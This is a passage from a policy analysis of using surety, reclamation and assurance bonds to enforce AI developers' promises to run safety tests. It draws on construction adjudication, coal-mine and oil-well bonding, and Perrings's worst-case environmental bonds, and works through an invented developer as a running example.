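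Compared with a conditional bond, an on-demand bond raises both the chance of forfeiture after a real breach (p in the earlier inequality) and the chance of wrongful forfeiture (q). Suppose an on-demand version of the invented developer's bond raised p from 0.2 to 0.6 and q from 0.02 to 0.1. The smallest bond that works would fall from $2.2 billion to $800 million. An honest developer's expected loss from wrongful forfeiture would rise from $44 million to $80 million, but locking up the smaller sum would cost only $40 million a year, so its total yearly cost would fall from about $156 million to $120 million. This assumes the beneficiary knows something about the testing. Otherwise p would equal q, and no bond would work, whatever its size.

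### Quick decisions that bind for the time being

British construction law offers an option between waiting for a court and paying on demand. Under the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996*, either party to a construction contract can refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The contract must be designed to have the adjudicator in place within 7 days, and the decision is due within 28 days after that. The party that brought the dispute can allow another 14 days, and the two parties can agree to more. The adjudicator must be impartial and can investigate the facts directly. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement finally resolves the dispute.

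*2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) reports a survey of 166 people involved in adjudication and ten of the bodies that appoint adjudicators. The Adjudication Society, which promotes adjudication, paid for part of the work. The appointing bodies received 2,264 cases in the year to April 2024, the most on record. Of the individuals, 16% said a case typically took 28 days, 48% said 29 to 42 days, and 32% said longer.

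About half (52%) said that none of their adjudicated disputes from that year had gone on to court or arbitration. These are the impressions of people who work in the system, but court records are consistent with them. The specialist construction court had published 219 judgments on enforcing adjudicators' decisions since October 2011, and it enforced 77% of the decisions in full. Only contested decisions reach the court, so the share of all decisions that the losing side obeys is presumably higher. Successful challenges mostly concerned the adjudicator's jurisdiction or the fairness of the procedure.

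The disputes are often fairly procedural. In the survey, 63% of respondents said the most common kind was the "smash-and-grab" claim, in which a contractor demands a sum because the other side missed a deadline or a required notice. Paperwork can settle such a claim in four weeks, but it could rarely show whether a team had tested an AI model at full effort.

FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, uses dispute boards instead in its standard contracts for large projects. In the 2017 editions, the parties appoint one or three experts at the start of the project. The board visits the site and follows the work, so it already knows the project when a dispute arises. It has 84 days to decide, and both sides must comply with the decision at once. If neither party objects within 28 days, the decision becomes final.

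### Why the surety checks the contractor

A surety's right to recover its money makes a bond resemble a loan. In a case before the Fifth Circuit, a surety paid more than $370,000 on a performance bond and about $1.1 million on a payment bond, then asked for $2 million in collateral from each of two parties that had promised to repay it. Individuals can also be bound by a promise to repay. In *American Bankers Insurance Company of Florida v. Irricon* (Fifth Circuit, 1999), the trial court had ordered a landscaping contractor and two people to reimburse the surety.

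But a contractor that defaults has often run out of money, which leaves the surety's right to recover its losses worth little. The surety therefore investigates the contractor before issuing the bond. Giuffrida and Rovigatti describe checks on its finances, experience, organization and current workload. The surety can also monitor the work afterwards. Riskier contractors pay higher premiums, which raise their bids and make them less likely to win the job. A bank that issues a letter of credit takes specific assets from the contractor as security, so it has no reason to assess the contractor's ability to build. A neutral party holding a developer's escrow deposit would likewise have no reason to assess the developer.

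Giuffrida and Rovigatti tested whether this checking works by studying the 2010 rise in the Miller Act threshold, after which federal construction contracts worth between $100,000 and $150,000 no longer needed a bond. Because these contracts also became exempt from some of the government's own checks, the two economists compared them with other service contracts of the same size, which became exempt from those checks but had never needed bonds. Losing the bond worsened schedule performance by 9% and cost performance by 4.2%.

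*Supplier selection and contract enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022), the later journal version, estimates that bonding reduces delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. After premiums, this would save about 4% of the federal construction budget. The method assumes that lighter government checks affect builders and other service providers in the same way, and the contracts affected by the change were small. The paper describes its evidence that the effect arises through selection and monitoring as only "suggestive".

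Fewer than 1% of federal construction contractors default. Some critics conclude that bonds are an unnecessary expense, while Giuffrida and Rovigatti argue that bonds help keep the rate this low. The default rate alone isn't enough to determine which view is right. According to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA Surety Bond Guarantee Program*, the surety industry doesn't report the total value of the bonds it issues, so it is hard to judge how large losses are relative to that total.

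Small firms often need help to get bonds. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) covers 80% to 90% of a surety's loss on bonds for such firms, and it guaranteed a record $10.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the SBA's *Growth in Demand for Manufacturing Drives Record Surety Bond Guarantees in FY25* (2026). That figure measures the program's size, not how often contractors fail. A small AI developer could have the same difficulty finding a surety.

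### What carries over to a skipped test

An owner who suspects weak concrete can drill into the wall years later, and if the builder walks away, another can finish the job. A skipped safety test, by contrast, may leave no trace. Testers could still learn something useful by running it after the model's release, but that would not fulfill the developer's promise to know the result before the public got access.

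The surety's usual payment would also be too small. Under A312, the surety pays roughly the cost of finishing the job minus what the owner still owes on the contract. Running the missing tests might cost the invented developer a few million dollars, while skipping them gains it $400 million, so a bond that paid only for the tests would barely deter it. The contract would have to fix a much larger sum in advance, and a court might treat that sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

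Notice and time to cure do carry over to AI development if they come before the release. If the developer had to send its test records to an outside reviewer six weeks before each launch, the reviewer could give notice of a missing test and the developer could run it without penalty. The developer would be in default only if it released the model without running the test. Before the release, the surety could also pay independent testers to do the work, provided that the developer gave them access to the model. After the release, the surety's only useful option is to pay the claim. This process would not reveal a test that the developer had run carelessly but documented properly.

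The distinction in *L & A* also applies to AI safety bonds. A large testing program will produce late logs and small departures from the plan, and a bond that any of these could trigger would mostly punish honest developers. A contract could limit default to failures that might have changed the release decision and require a formal declaration that names the failure.

An owner that declares a default under an A312 performance bond must terminate the contract, commit the rest of the contract price and live with the disruption, which discourages false claims. A regulator that called an AI developer's safety bond would lose nothing comparable, so the adjudicator would have to guard against false claims.

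An interim decision could work well here if the adjudicators understood dangerous-capability tests. The 28-day case would have to begin when the reviewer gave notice, because a case that began on release day would end only after the developer had gained its four-week head start. If the decision went against the developer after a release, the money could move into escrow until a court or arbitrator made a final ruling. An early mistake could then be reversed, which would reduce the harm from a wrongful forfeiture.

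### Whether a surety could price a developer's conduct

At construction rates, a $2.2 billion bond would cost the developer between $11 million and $67 million, compared with $111 million to lock up the same sum for a year. But those rates come from a business where defaults are rare and mostly involve contractors that can't finish the work. A developer that skips its tests is usually solvent and skips them because doing so is profitable.

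A surety that can recover everything it pays out from a rich developer loses money only if the developer goes broke. This weakens its reason to look at testing at all, and its premium would depend mainly on the developer's credit. A careful check of a construction firm's finances helps predict whether it will finish the building, but a similar check of an AI company is much less useful for predicting whether it will run its tests properly.

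One solution would be to make the surety permanently bear part of each loss. If it could recover only 80% of its losses from the developer, the developer would have less at stake, and the bond would have to grow from $2.2 billion to about $2.8 billion to deter it from skipping its tests. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.02, the surety would then expect to lose about $111 million on a developer that planned to skip its tests and $11 million on an honest one. That $100 million difference would give the surety a reason to find out which kind of developer it was dealing with, and it could demand access to the testing records before issuing the bond. The SBA's program similarly leaves sureties with 10% to 20% of their losses, presumably to keep them careful.

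A surety could also require senior executives to repay part of any loss themselves, as the trial court ordered the two people in the *Irricon* case to do.

The surety would still have very little evidence for judging the risk. Builders have long records of finished and failed projects, whereas safety frameworks are only a few years old and no adjudicator has ruled on a bonded breach of one. In any case, sureties mainly decide whether to accept a customer rather than finely estimating the odds of each loss. According to the National Academies, underwriters treat every bond as a potential total loss and base their charge on the full contract value even when the owner asks for a smaller bond. The National Academies also warn that sureties with limited experience of an unfamiliar obligation may decline it or add the risk to their price.

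## Reclamation bonds for mines and oil wells

A construction owner wants the building and watches the work. Once a coal company has mined a site, it has already made its money, and cleaning up earns it nothing. The AI developer in the running example would be in a similar position after an early release, because it would keep its four-week lead whatever anyone later learned about the tests.

Landowners once relied on contracts to get mined land restored, and courts did not always help them. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes an Oklahoma coal company that broke a detailed promise to restore a couple's farm. A jury awarded the couple $5,000, but the state's supreme court cut this to $300, the amount by which the damage had lowered the farm's market value. A customer who sued an AI developer for skipping a promised safety test might also recover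 little if the omission had harmed nobody. West Virginia's 1939 restoration law, the first general one, instead made strip miners post cash or a surety's guarantee for every acre and lose it if they didn't restore the land.

### The 1977 law

Congress required reclamation bonds for coal mining nationwide in the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. The U.S. Code section *Performance bonds* requires the operator to file its bond after the regulator approves the permit application but before it issues the permit. The regulator is a state agency in most coal states and a federal office elsewhere.

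The regulator sets the bond, which must be enough to finish the restoration plan if the regulator has to do the work itself. It considers the terrain, geology, water and likely difficulty of replanting, and adjusts the bond when the mined area or the expected cost changes. The bond can be too low if the estimate omits costs. At a mine on Navajo land, the operator left out costs such as bringing in machinery, and federal officials did not notice at first. Correcting this and allowing for inflation added $5.7 million to the bond.

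The operator gets its security back in stages:

1. The regulator can release 60% once the operator has filled and regraded the land and controlled its drainage.
2. It can release more once new plants have taken hold, but keeps enough to pay someone else to replant.
3. It releases the rest only after a liability period, in which the operator stays responsible for the plants. This lasts five years where more than 26 inches of rain falls annually and ten years in drier places.

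Inspectors can check each stage on the ground. West Virginia, for example, requires land returning to forest to have at least 500 woody plants per acre, from at least five tree species. Regulators must also make an average of one partial inspection a month and one complete inspection a quarter at every active mine.

For a mine, p in the earlier inequality is close to one and q is close to zero, because a bare hillside is hard to hide and easy to tell from a restored one. The smallest bond that deters is then roughly g, the money the operator saves by leaving the site unrestored. A bond equal to the cost of restoration can therefore be enough for a mine, while the AI developer's bond has to be several times its gain.

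### What counts as security

Regulators accept several forms of security, which differ in who would pay. The amounts below come from GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), an audit for Congress that counted about $10.2 billion in security held in 2017.

| Form | What stands behind the promise | Held in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A surety company, which pays or, if the regulator agrees, restores the land itself | $7.8 billion (76%) |
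| Collateral bond | Assets such as cash, letters of credit, government bonds or a claim on land | $1.2 billion (12%) |
| Self-bond | Only the operator's own promise to pay | $1.2 billion (12%) |
| Bond pool | A shared fund that tops up bonds set below the full cost | Six states had a pool or similar system |

Operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. Excluding bond pools, the money covered the required reclamation work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. In the rest, regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough. Shortfalls arose when operators departed from their mining plans or when water pollution appeared that was not included in the cost estimate.

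Raising a bond late in a mine's life is difficult. The operator of one Utah mine stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. In 2014 the state recalculated the mine's reclamation costs and asked for about $195,000 on top of the existing $445,000 bond, but the operator never provided it. The state took the original bond in 2017, and an official expected it to cover the reclamation after all.

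A 2001 West Virginia law set reclamation bonds at $1,000 to $5,000 per acre. The West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021) found that bonds had covered only 10% of actual cleanup costs on forfeited sites. Most of the rest now comes from a tax of 27.9 cents on each ton of coal, paid into a state pool. At that 10% rate, an operator facing $10 million of work would lose about $1 million by abandoning it, apart from any other penalties. The pool pays for cleanup but does little to deter abandonment, and its income falls when coal production declines, which is also when more mines close.

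The state also reduced bonds for companies that had won awards for restoring land. Two companies that received these discounts had 41 forfeited permits between them, and cleaning up those sites had cost more than $18.6 million by August 2019.

### Self-bonds and the coal bankruptcies

A self-bond saves an operator the surety's premium and the cost of setting money aside. To qualify, the operator must have a history of solvency and pass one of several tests, such as an A credit rating or a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds cannot exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. States can refuse self-bonds, and only eight held any in 2017.

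Three of the largest American coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Alpha Natural Resources, which filed in 2015, was the only company with self-bonds in West Virginia and had about $244 million of them, according to an earlier report by the West Virginia Legislative Auditor. The state then had to negotiate for actual funding. Insurance Journal's *West Virginia, Alpha Natural Reach $300M Mine Cleanup Deal* (2016) reports that Alpha agreed to post $100 million in new penal bonds and $39 million in cash bonds or letters of credit, and to spend $109 million on restoration and water treatment over ten years. Alpha's existing surety bonds stayed in place.

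West Virginia got something by bargaining with bankrupt coal companies, and none of the six big ones that went bankrupt between April 2014 and January 2016 had forfeited a bond in the state by 2018. But a bond is supposed to make this bargaining unnecessary, and some of the mines moved to companies that soon had trouble of their own.

According to GAO, regulators struggle to judge an operator's financial health and to replace a self-bond once the operator no longer qualifies for it. Sureties are least willing to cover an operator that has lost its credit rating. In August 2016 the federal mining office advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, and GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing them. Congress had not abolished them by February 2026.

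### The Texas experiment

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner must seal it with cement to keep oil, gas and salty water out of the groundwater. Regulators require bonds mainly because small drillers could otherwise escape this cost by going bankrupt and leaving "orphan wells" for the state to seal. The best evidence on whether the bonds work is *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), a study of Texas.

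Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991, and in June 2001 it passed a law extending the requirement to all. An operator with one to ten wells had to provide a $25,000 bond, according to McFarland in *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. This was a modest sum, but a large one for the fifth of Texas producers who earned less than about $27,000 a year.

The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual license. Renewals were spread over the following 12 months, and the state set each company's renewal month based on the date of its first application. Companies could not change their dates, and those with different renewal months produced similar amounts. In mid-2002, some companies therefore had to have bonds while otherwise similar ones did not. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the bond from that of other factors,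 such as a change in oil prices.

The appendix by Boomhower gives the main results:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | Up by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from roughly 10% a year |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down by about 5% once bonded |
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing producers | Down by 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down by about 24% |
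| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | Down by about 69% |

Small companies accounted for most of the departures. Among the smallest fifth, about 28% left in the year of the change, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate only rose from 7.0% to 7.1%. Some small companies also sold their drilling leases just before their renewal dates. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, although some high-cost production stopped.

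The results for departures and output are the most secure, because they rely on the staggered renewal dates. The figures for wells, violations and blowouts compare Texas before and after the change, so something else could have contributed. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes. When Louisiana is used as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts is smaller, at 51%, but still large. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) also points out that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. A general improvement in Texas drilling should have affected both groups.

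If a bankrupt driller leaves a mess, the surety pays, so the bond influences the driller only indirectly, through pressure from the surety, as in construction. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, the dissertation behind the article, explains that if the surety could not observe a driller's safety effort, its premiums would drive some weak companies out of business but make the survivors no more careful. A surety that could not tell a thorough safety test from a cursory one would have the same limited effect on AI developers.

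The Texas bonds improved behavior even though they were too small to pay for sealing the wells. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* reports that sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so a $25,000 bond covering ten wells might not pay for even one. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average cost of sealing an orphan well in 11 of 13 states.

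Owners can also pass the duty to seal a well on to another company. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to move to companies with lower revenue. The transferred wells then produced similar amounts but were less likely to be sealed. The study covers four states, including Texas, so Texas's bond rule evidently did not end the practice.

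### Why a regulator may not call the bond

In March 2020 the West Virginia coal operator ERP Environmental Fund ran out of money, laid off all its staff and abandoned its mines. It held more than 100 permits, nearly all bought from another coal company's bankruptcy in 2015. According to Patterson, *W.Va. Regulators Sue Coal Operator ERP, Here’s Why It Matters*, the state had already issued 160 notices of violation and 118 orders for failing to fix problems. One of the mines needed constant pumping, at $900,000 a year, to keep polluted water out of a river that supplied thousands of people.

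The breach was clear, and ERP had $115 million in surety bonds. But instead of revoking the permits and collecting on the bonds, the state asked a court to appoint a receiver for the company, an outside manager who would run the sites and carry out the cleanup.

Most of ERP's bonds came from one surety, Indemnity National, which also backed $620 million, or 66.9%, of the state's coal bonds. In its court filing, the state warned that calling ERP's bonds risked "potentially bankrupting the Defendant's principal surety" and that taking over the mines would overwhelm the state's reclamation fund. *Too Liable To Regulate*, by Macey, Baer and Drall, uses the case to illustrate companies whose cleanup debts are so large that regulators stop enforcing the law against them.

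The state's reluctance makes financial sense. Patterson reported that the state estimated the cost of restoring ERP's sites at $230 million or more. Even if Indemnity had paid in full, the state would have received $115 million, at most half the cost. The state's reclamation funds held about $190 million a year later, and they also had to cover every other abandoned mine.

If Indemnity had failed, mine operators that had done nothing wrong would also have been harmed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, an operator whose surety becomes insolvent counts as having no bond. It has at most 90 days to replace the bond, then must stop mining and start restoring the land. Operators responsible for two-thirds of the state's bonds by value would have been looking for a new surety at the same time. Macey and colleagues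 report that well-capitalized insurers had already left this declining market, so many operators might not have found one.

Indemnity's business made its failure plausible. By 2022 it bonded 472 coal mines, only 49 of which produced more than trivial amounts of coal. About half of its total bond liability came from mines that had produced nothing since 2015. Its yearly premiums grew from $2.9 million in 2013 to $105 million in 2023.

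Asking for a receiver in March 2020 was defensible because it offered a way to keep the pumps running, and Indemnity agreed to put up $1 million for the first 90 days. Accounts of what followed differ somewhat. Macey and colleagues write that the state decided not to pursue payment from Indemnity, while the Legislative Auditor records that ERP had forfeited several permits by 2021 and sold others. The receivership was still running in September 2025, when the Circuit Court of Kanawha County's *Order Regarding Motion of Special Receiver to Enforce Receivership Order* (2025) dealt with another dispute over it.

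Other coal operators that watched these events could reasonably conclude that their own bonds were safe too if the same surety had issued them. In the inequality, p can be close to zero even when detection is almost certain. Morgan, a Sierra Club lawyer, blames the state for creating its own dilemma by accepting unreliable bonds and underfunding its pool. He notes that Ohio's pool held $22.2 million against $544.8 million in potential costs.

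The same thing can happen without a surety. Diversified Energy owned roughly 68,000 oil and gas wells, and Macey and colleagues estimate that sealing them would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, over three times the company's 2023 revenue. Pennsylvania agreed in 2021 to let it seal just 50 wells a year. Macey and colleagues calculate that sealing the company's existing wells in the state at that pace would take about 740 years.

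There is a case for bonds that set aside enough liquid assets in advance to cover the full cost of reclamation, so that a regulator never has to depend on a financially weak company or surety. West Virginia's Legislative Auditor recommended limiting how much one surety can underwrite, as several other states already do. The state's House of Delegates instead approved a bill for a new mutual insurer with $50 million of public money to issue mine bonds, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *House of Delegates approves bill to aid mine reclamation*. Such an insurer could keep operators bonded, but a regulator that called its bonds would partly be moving money from one public fund to another.

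West Virginia's legislature had reasons to avoid requiring bigger bonds. The state code includes a finding that higher bond amounts would cause coal companies undue financial hardship. When bonds are set too low at the start, the industry may be too weak to make up the shortfall by the time it is obvious.

### Releasing an AI developer's bond in stages

Staged release would reduce the cost of a safety bond, but the release schedule used for mines needs to change. A coal regulator can return 60% of a bond after regrading because most of the expensive work is done and the rest still covers the remaining work. An AI developer's bond has to deter breaches that might be discovered later, so it should be returned gradually as later discovery becomes less likely.

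Suppose the developer's 20% chance of getting caught splits evenly between the first three months, when an auditor reads the logs, and the rest of the year, when an employee might come forward, and the 2% chance of a wrongful finding splits the same way. If the developer gets back 60% of its $2.2 billion after three months, a later discovery costs it only about $890 million. Its expected penalty for skipping the tests, minus what an honest developer would expect to lose to wrongful findings, falls from $400 million to about $280 million, and skipping them becomes profitable again.

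Raising the initial bond to about $3.2 billion restores the full $400 million. At five percentage points a year, this staged bond costs the developer about $87 million, compared with $111 million for locking up $2.2 billion for the whole year, because most of the larger sum comes back early. Expected wrongful losses stay at $44 million. However, the developer would have to find an extra billion dollars for three months, which a smaller company might not manage.

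*Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* proposes an "environmental earnout", which holds back part of the profits from a mine or well until the operator has restored the land. An AI developer could similarly leave part of a new model's revenue with a neutral holder until the review period ended. The amount held would grow with the gain from an early release, and the developer would need little money up front. With a 20% chance of detection, though, holding back only the gain would be far too weak a deterrent, so this could only supplement a bond.

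### Whose promise stands behind the bond

Large AI developers may ask to self-bond, which would save the invented company its $111 million lock-up cost. They are much richer than most coal companies were, and a solvent developer's unsecured promise to pay $2.2 billion is a real debt. But a developer has the strongest reason to rush a release when it is running out of money, which is also when its promise to pay is worth least.

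Under the coal rules, a $2.2 billion self-bond would require about $8.9 billion in tangible net worth. That test would not count much of what makes an AI company valuable, such as its software and reputation. A contract could require the developer to replace its promise with cash if its finances weakened, but coal regulators found this hard to enforce, so the demand would have to come well before any crisis. Discounts for a good safety reputation carry a similar risk, as West Virginia's award winners showed.

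Relying on one surety for many developers would also be dangerous. A company that backed eight developers for $2.2 billion each would have promised almost $18 billion. If a single rich developer broke its promise, the surety could recover its loss from that developer and would not be ruined. But if funding for the whole industry dried up, several developers could fail at once, and a regulator might hesitate to call any bond for fear of leaving the others without cover. Limiting each surety's share would help, and cash deposits would avoid this particular problem.

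An AI regulator would avoid one burden that kept West Virginia from acting. A state that takes over a mine becomes responsible for its pumps and polluted water. If an AI regulator takes money from a solvent developer that skipped its tests, the developer stays in business and the regulator has nothing to clean up. The regulator might still hold back if the loss could bankrupt a weak company, which is another reason to scale the forfeited share to the seriousness of the breach.

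The developer might also try to shift its obligation to another company, as oil companies do with old wells. If a thinly funded subsidiary released the model, the bond would be useless unless it covered release by any company.

The Texas bond rule is a limited guide to how bonds would affect large AI developers. The biggest drillers barely reacted to it, probably because they already had enough assets at risk to care about the damage they caused. A large AI developer also has plenty of assets, but it risks little by skipping a test when doing so seems harmless, because California caps the fine at $1 million. A bond on the promise to test would therefore add much more to the developer's potential loss than the Texas bonds added to a large driller's.

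The Texas rule drove out some small drillers, which was partly a benefit because those that left tended to have worse environmental records. There is no comparable evidence that small AI developers test less carefully than large ones, so a bond that pushed them out of the market could reduce competition without making the remaining models any safer.

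## Bonds for harms that cannot yet be measured

A coal regulator can estimate the cost of regrading a hillside because contractors have regraded thousands of them. Nobody has such a record for a new chemical, or for an AI model with abilities that no earlier model had. Some economists have proposed a bond for these cases that starts at the cost of the worst plausible harm and shrinks as research rules that harm out.

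### Paying a firm to study its own product

Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, begins with activities that have no precedent. Nobody can calculate the chance of harm from such an activity, or even list all the harms it might cause. Only research done in advance can supply the missing information, and a firm has little reason to look for harms that would fall on other people years later. The danger is an unexpected harm like the severe birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide.

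Perrings would have the firm leave a deposit with the environmental authority. For the familiar parts of the activity, the deposit covers the expected cost of harm, meaning each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For the unprecedented parts, the authority adds the worst loss that it would not find very surprising, in effect treating that loss as certain until someone shows otherwise. Perrings takes this use of surprise from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who replaced probabilities with degrees of disbelief. The Chernobyl disaster may not have changed the probability of a meltdown at similar reactors, but it made a meltdown much harder to disbelieve.

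The authority revises the deposit as research comes in, which gives the firm a reason to pay for research. A $1 billion bond costs the firm $50 million a year if it gives up 5% interest on the money. A study that is expected to halve the bond would save $25 million a year, so the firm would pay anything less than that for it, even if the bond had only a year left. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar of research saves one dollar on the bond. In a companion paper, *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, Perrings calls the worst case "no more than a place to start".

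The bond also affects when the firm launches its product. If the firm expects to earn $30 million in a year, it will not launch while the bond is above $600 million, because the lost interest would exceed the profit. It can do more research or give up. Perrings compares the firm to a job seeker who turns down offers until one pays an acceptable wage. The authority can thus delay a worrying activity without banning it.

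The authority spends the bonds' interest on public research, so the most alarming activities generate the most research money. Public research matters because firms' own research, Perrings expects, "would tend to downplay the environmental costs of innovative activities".

### The flexible assurance bond

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) turns this kind of bond into a regulatory scheme. A firm pays directly for the damage it is known to cause. It also pays into an interest-bearing escrow account an amount equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future. The firm gets the deposit back, with part of the interest, only if it can prove that the suspected damage did not occur or will not occur. Otherwise the money pays for repairs and compensates the people harmed.

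*An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) says that the regulator sets the worst-case estimate on the advice of independent scientists. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) suggests that the US Environmental Protection Agency or a new independent agency could hold the money. A court-like body would settle disputes over refunds, and the firm would have to prove its case.

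A regulator normally has to show that a product is harmful, so doubt favors the firm. For example, it is usually impossible to prove that a chemical company's waste dump caused a particular neighbor's death. Under the bond, doubt instead costs the firm money for as long as it lasts. The firm can reduce the doubt through research, or reduce the possible damage by changing how it operates. Costanza and Cornwell expect the cost of locking up the money to be minimal on average, which seems optimistic for a fast-growing company.

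The simplest precedent for a safety bond is the deposit on a glass bottle, which the buyer gets back by returning the bottle. Deciding when to refund a bond is harder than checking that a bottle has been returned, because a firm may need decades of evidence to show that its product will do no harm.

### A test in a computer game

Cornwell and Costanza tested the scheme with a game in which each player ran a simulated company for 60 simulated years. Players chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first the company paid for environmental damage after it happened, and the amount varied partly at random to imitate the uncertainty of detection and lawsuits. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond. The company then made one large deposit and received yearly refunds, which were larger when it released less waste.

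Thirty-six people, including EPA staff and students and faculty in Maryland and Stockholm, played 101 games. The researchers told them to maximize profits, but also that they might want to think about environmental damage. They scored each phase by profit per unit of waste.

The simulated company did better under the bond even with nobody playing, scoring 9.7 against 4.6 in 33 runs. Cornwell and Costanza subtracted these scores to isolate the players' contribution. On the adjusted scores, the pay-later system still produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit. They had expected the bond to help most when payment for damage was most uncertain, but the level of uncertainty made no significant difference, possibly because the game did not show players how uncertain payment was.

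The result is encouraging but weak. The bond always came second, and players' scores rose as they played more games, so some of the improvement within a game may have come from practice. Starting half the players with the bond would have separated the two effects. Players also had no research to buy, since the simulation measured their waste exactly. The game therefore tested whether refunds encourage firms to cut known pollution, not Perrings's main claim that refunds would encourage firms to look for unknown dangers.

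### Three limits

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991), a working paper published in a journal in 1993, draws on the economics of employers' bonds. It concentrates on the problems of moral hazard, firms' lack of ready money, and legal restrictions on contracts.

One moral hazard is that the authority holding the bond may invent a breach to keep the money. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) argues that courts provide good protection against this if the agreement is clear. In a 1992 Pennsylvania case, for example, the state refused to release a coal company's bond because polluted water was seeping out near the mine. A hearing board ruled against the state, which had not shown that the water came from the mine.

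This reply works less well for the flexible assurance bond, because the company would have had to prove that the water came from somewhere else. The state could have kept the money while the evidence was unclear. Even a firm that eventually won could wait a long time. According to 1986 testimony to Congress, hearings over the release of Pennsylvania mining bonds averaged 16 months.

Raising the cash for a bond is a problem mostly for small firms. Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favor large companies but consider this desirable, because a company that cannot cover the damage it might do should not pass the cost to the public. Their argument is persuasive when the worst-case estimate is realistic. If an inflated estimate keeps out a small firm with a safe product, the public loses the product and gains no safety.

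The main legal restriction is courts' reluctance to enforce contractual penalties, but they have been more willing to enforce bonds required by statute. Boyd cites rulings from Kentucky and Pennsylvania in 1983 that let the state take a mining company's whole bond. In the Pennsylvania case, the state did not have to prove a matching loss.

### Closing hazardous-waste sites

US waste law deals with an easier problem, the risk that firms disappear before they pay for cleanup. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the owner of a hazardous-waste site must show that it can pay to close the site, maintain and monitor it for decades afterward, and compensate outsiders for injuries and property damage.

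Boyd notes that bonds usually guarantee known duties, such as capping a landfill, while insurance usually covers uncertain harms, such as a future leak. Insurers can price a leak because many landfills have leaked before. Perrings's bond is for harms with no such record, so the waste rules are only indirect evidence about that bond.

An owner can buy a bond or insurance, pay into a trust fund, or pass a financial test. The test requires a good credit rating or healthy financial ratios, along with conditions such as enough net worth. Using the test costs the owner almost nothing. The EPA estimated that a similar test for municipal landfills would save their owners about $77 million a year.

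The test, like the coal industry's self-bonds, can fail when it is most needed. Dow Corning went from an AA credit rating to bankruptcy between 1994 and 1995, largely because of lawsuits over breast implants. It then told Michigan that it still passed the test for one of its waste sites, based on accounts that left out certain liabilities because of the bankruptcy, but Michigan rejected the claim. A company that fails the test has up to 90 days after the end of its financial year to notify the regulator, and another 120 days to find a replacement guarantee.

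The guaranteed sums are often too low even when the guarantee is sound. In one EPA study, 89 of 100 facilities had underestimated their closure costs, by a total of about $450 million. Another found that 19% of the hazardous-waste sites it examined were not complying with the assurance rules.

Boyd nevertheless concludes that the rules have significantly improved cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement. The evidence is incomplete, because many of the largest obligations will not come due for decades. Guarantees may also end too early. The UC Davis School of Law's *Reallocating Environmental Risk* points out that builders who replace a destroyed wetland usually have to guarantee the new one for only five to ten years, which is too short to tell whether it works.

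The 1980 Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of toxic sites, also directs the EPA to require financial assurance from classes of facilities that handle hazardous substances. In January 2017 the agency proposed such a rule for hard-rock mines, which extract metals such as gold and copper. It dropped the proposal that December, saying modern mining practices and existing state and federal programs had already reduced the risk. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2019, accepting the EPA's view that the relevant risk was taxpayers having to pay for cleanups, not the danger to health or the environment. Twenty years before, the EPA's inspector general had found strong agreement among officials that financial assurance at mines was largely inadequate, although rules may have improved since.

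One American case came close to Perrings's idea. In 1998 an appeals board at the Department of the Interior reviewed a project on public land that might affect groundwater in ways nobody understood. The board thought the land agency should have required a bond against this uncertainty, and could have reduced the bond if further studies settled the question.

### A worst case with no sensible price

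Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, recommends assurance bonds for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, because both its risks and its benefits are very uncertain. A firm could go ahead despite a credible risk, but it would have to bear the cost of the uncertainty. The same argument is attractive for AI because a regulator could require a bond without proving that a model was dangerous or banning it as a precaution, though it would have to decide how large the bond should be.

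Suppose the worst plausible outcome is that someone uses a model to start a pandemic that kills a million people. If the regulator values each life at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use, the bond is $10 trillion. Locking up that much money at 5% a year would cost $500 billion annually. A developer that expected the model to earn $2 billion in its first year could accept a bond of at most $40 billion, so research would have to shrink the worst case by a factor of 250 before the launch made sense. Until then the bond would amount to a ban, which a regulator could impose more openly by prohibiting the launch.

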